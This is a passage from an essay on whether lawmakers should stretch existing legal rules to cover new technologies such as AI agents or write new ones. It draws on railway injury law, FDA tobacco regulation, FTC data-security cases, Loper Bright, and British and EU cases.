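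Stretching an old rule worked less well for railways. An English court had decided that a servant couldn't sue his master over an overloaded van, because he was as well placed as his master to notice the danger. In 1842 a Massachusetts court applied similar reasoning to railway workers. Better brakes and automatic couplers later made the work much safer, but only the companies could install them. In 1890, 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars, or 17%, had train brakes. Congress made the equipment compulsory in 1893, and railways that failed to install it could no longer argue that their workers had accepted the risk. Here the accumulated case law was part of the problem, because it kept courts using a poor analogy for half a century.

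Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, cites workers' compensation as evidence that the law of injuries adapts well to new technology. But legislatures created those schemes, partly because injured workers kept losing in court, so they are at least as good an example of writing a new rule as of adapting an old one.

### Can a rule be neutral about technology?

If special laws age badly, a legislature might try to write laws that name no technology. Bennett Moses tests this idea on car brakes.

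| Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Every car must have anti-lock brakes | Shuts out any other brake that works as well |
| Every car must stop within a set distance on a wet road | Shuts out a car that protects people in some other way, such as by bouncing harmlessly off them |
| Everyone must act so as to preserve human life | Shuts out nothing, but doesn't tell a carmaker what to build |

The middle rule is usually the best. It applies fairly to all existing brakes, and an inspector can check compliance with a tape measure because stopping distance is a number. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well an agent answers a customer's complaint, so neutral rules for agents tend to resemble the last row, with words like "reasonable", "fair" and "appropriate".

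Bennett Moses concludes that no drafting technique can guarantee fair treatment of technologies that don't exist yet, and that agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep the law up to date. For example, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to get copyright owners paid for digital copying, but it wrote the law around digital tapes, and people soon copied music over the internet instead.

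### Choosing an analogy

To stretch a rule, a lawyer has to argue that the new thing is like something the rule already covers. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) advises asking which features matter for the purpose of the rule. A car and a wagon both have four wheels, which is relevant to a law on axles but not to one on speed limits. In 1916, a federal court in Montana considered whether a law on confiscating wagons used to smuggle liquor covered a car. A car carries liquor as well as a wagon does, but the court read the law strictly and did not allow the car to be confiscated. Congress added cars to the law the following year.

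An analogy can also go too far. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required submarines to follow the same rule as surface warships, which had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine has no room for the crew and can't safely escort the ship to port, so navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. The rule technically still binds the countries that signed.

American courts made a similar mistake with junk email. They stretched trespass to chattels, an old rule about interfering with other people's movable property, to cover spam, and then applied it to useful web-searching programs and non-commercial messages too. Lessig had suggested a law requiring senders to label spam. Congress passed an anti-spam law in 2003, but filters probably did more to keep inboxes usable, so neither the old rule nor the new one was a great success.

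Crootof and Ard also warn that the wording of the question can influence the answer. Asking whether Uber is a taxi company or a data company suggests that exactly one existing regime applies, while asking whether Uber fits any existing category suggests that it needs a new law. Each side will prefer the wording that favours it.

### Tobacco as a drug

Stretching a rule can also let officials make a decision that belongs to the legislature. A clear American example is the FDA's attempt to regulate cigarettes. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a drug to include anything, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". For decades the FDA said this didn't cover ordinary cigarettes, because their makers claimed no health effects. But in 1996, relying partly on tobacco companies' documents, it argued that the companies intended nicotine to affect the body,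 which made nicotine a drug and a cigarette a device for delivering it. It then restricted sales and advertising to young people.

The tobacco companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The main difficulty was the Act's requirement that a device be reasonably safe, rather than the definition. The FDA had itself found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so the majority reasoned that if cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have to ban them. But since 1965 Congress had passed six laws on tobacco, all on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority didn't believe that Congress had given the FDA so important a decision "in so cryptic a fashion".

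The scope term could be stretched to cover cigarettes, but the duty attached to it made no sense for them. Congress solved this problem in 2009 with a law that has the FDA regulate tobacco by what is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", a test that a deadly product can meet. The law also bars the FDA from banning all cigarettes. The failed attempt was of some use, since Congress told the FDA to reissue much of its 1996 rule, but the delay lasted 13 years.

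The new law also became outdated. It covered products "made or derived from tobacco", but some e-cigarette companies switched to nicotine made in a laboratory, so Congress had to amend the definition in 2022 to include nicotine from any source.

### Weak data security as an unfair practice

The Federal Trade Commission had more success with the word "unfair". No general federal law required businesses to protect customers' data, so in the early 2000s the FTC began to treat careless security as an unfair or deceptive practice. Companies nearly always settled. By early 2014 the agency had 50 settlements, which lawyers studied much like case law, although no appeals court had approved the theory.

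Wyndham, a hotel group, refused to settle. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken the card details of more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud, according to the FTC. The agency alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and used passwords that were easy to guess. Wyndham cited the tobacco case and argued that Congress wouldn't have passed narrower data laws if the FTC already had this power. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. It also held that the statute had given Wyndham fair notice, even though the FTC had never issued a regulation on the subject.

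LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, did better in court. An employee had installed file-sharing software, which made a file with details of about 9,300 patients available to others on the network. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In 2018 another appeals court assumed that LabMD had acted unfairly but threw out the order, because it didn't require or prohibit anything specific enough for a court to enforce. The ruling was of little use to LabMD, which had stopped operating in 2014, but the FTC has written more detailed orders since.

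The FTC's reading survived where the FDA's failed partly because Congress deliberately chose an open-ended word, "unfair", and partly because the FTC could apply it without banning the business it was regulating. But an open-ended word lets an agency act without specifying what anyone must do. Using consumer law to regulate how companies test their models would probably have the same weakness.

### How far can American agencies stretch a statute now?

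The FTC built up its data-security cases at a time when courts often accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now have to find the best reading themselves. An agency's opinion can still persuade them, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the statute was new. If an agency first decides in 2026 that a word from 1938 covers AI agents, its reading won't have that history behind it.

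In 2025, a federal court in Texas applied the new approach to the word "device". An FDA rule had treated tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself as medical devices. The judge held that such tests are professional services, not devices, and the FDA withdrew the rule. A company whose AI prescribes drugs might make the same argument.

The major questions doctrine limits agencies further by requiring clear authorisation from Congress before they make a decision of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), drawing on the tobacco case. The FTC can probably still sue a shop whose AI agent lies about its stock, but it would very likely lose if it claimed that its power over "unfair" practices lets it license every foundation model.

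These limits apply to federal agencies that want to do more. An agency can usually decline to enforce a rule without defending the choice in court, and it can drop its own guidance, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did with its circulars on credit. Federal agencies can therefore now narrow an old rule more easily than they can extend it, unless the affected companies want the extension, as device makers did with change control plans before Congress wrote them into law. State courts can keep stretching state law, and Congress can restore some flexibility by using words such as "appropriate" in new statutes, which *Loper Bright* allows.

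### Britain and the European Union

British courts have no major questions doctrine. They decide for themselves what a statute means, but they often treat it as "always speaking", so that its words can apply to things its drafters never imagined. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that a 1990 Act on embryo research didn't cover cloned embryos, because the Act described an embryo as the result of fertilisation and cloning doesn't involve fertilisation. Parliament banned reproductive cloning 19 days later. In 2003 the House of Lords held that the 1990 Act had covered cloned embryos all along, because Parliament had meant to regulate every live human embryo outside the body. Parliament had passed the new statute more than a year before the courts settled what the old one meant, but parliaments are rarely as united as this one was on cloning.

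In the EU, the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what EU law means. It pays close attention to a law's purpose, which makes old rules easier to stretch. In 2017 it ruled that Uber's service in Barcelona was a transport service, although the company described itself as a digital go-between. But the EU treaties let only the legislature settle the "essential elements" of a law, so the Commission, like an American agency, can't fill a large gap by itself.

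### Questions for a legislator

The table restates these arguments as questions. A "yes" to any of them is a reason to amend the old rule or write a new one.

| Question | Where it mattered |
|---|---|
| Does the old rule depend on a fact that the technology has changed? | Shopkeepers could see a customer's age, and websites couldn't |
| Would obeying the whole of the old rule be impossible or absurd? | Submarines had no room for rescued crews |
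| Are the people at risk unable to bargain with whoever creates the risk? | Railway workers couldn't choose the brakes |
| Can you describe the result you want so that somebody can measure it? | Stopping distance on a wet road |
| If the new rule is wrong, will somebody be able to get it changed? | Lift operators had a union to defend their licences |
| Would an official otherwise make a choice that voters expect you to make? | Whether cigarettes should stay on sale |

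Most of these authors would accept the question about changed facts, but they disagree about how often the answer is yes. Dickinson thinks legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". Lessig expected the internet to upset many old rules at once, and he was largely right about privacy and children's access.

Easterbrook and Earl trust people to bargain for their own arrangements. Herbosch is more doubtful, because users of a complex system may not understand its risks even after a warning. In that case, he would put more of the responsibility on the developer.

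The sharpest disagreement is about which mistakes in a new law are hardest to avoid or correct. Dickinson, like Crootof and Ard, starts from the theory that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than the general public. Dickinson concludes that the largest technology companies will shape any new law to suit themselves. Crootof and Ard conclude almost the opposite, that companies will fight to change a law that is too strict, while the scattered people harmed by a lax one may never manage to change it. Dickinson's account seems more accurate while a bill is being drafted, and Crootof and Ard's once it is in force. To address both concerns, a legislature could start with a restriction and lift it if companies produce evidence of safety, though large companies can afford to produce that evidence more easily than small ones.

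Scholars also haven't agreed on who should stretch existing rules. Dickinson trusts judges, who build up the law case by case, and distrusts agencies that rely on informal guidance, because such guidance escapes democratic control. Crootof and Ard discuss the problem but, according to a review on Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, they don't work out which institution is best placed to decide.
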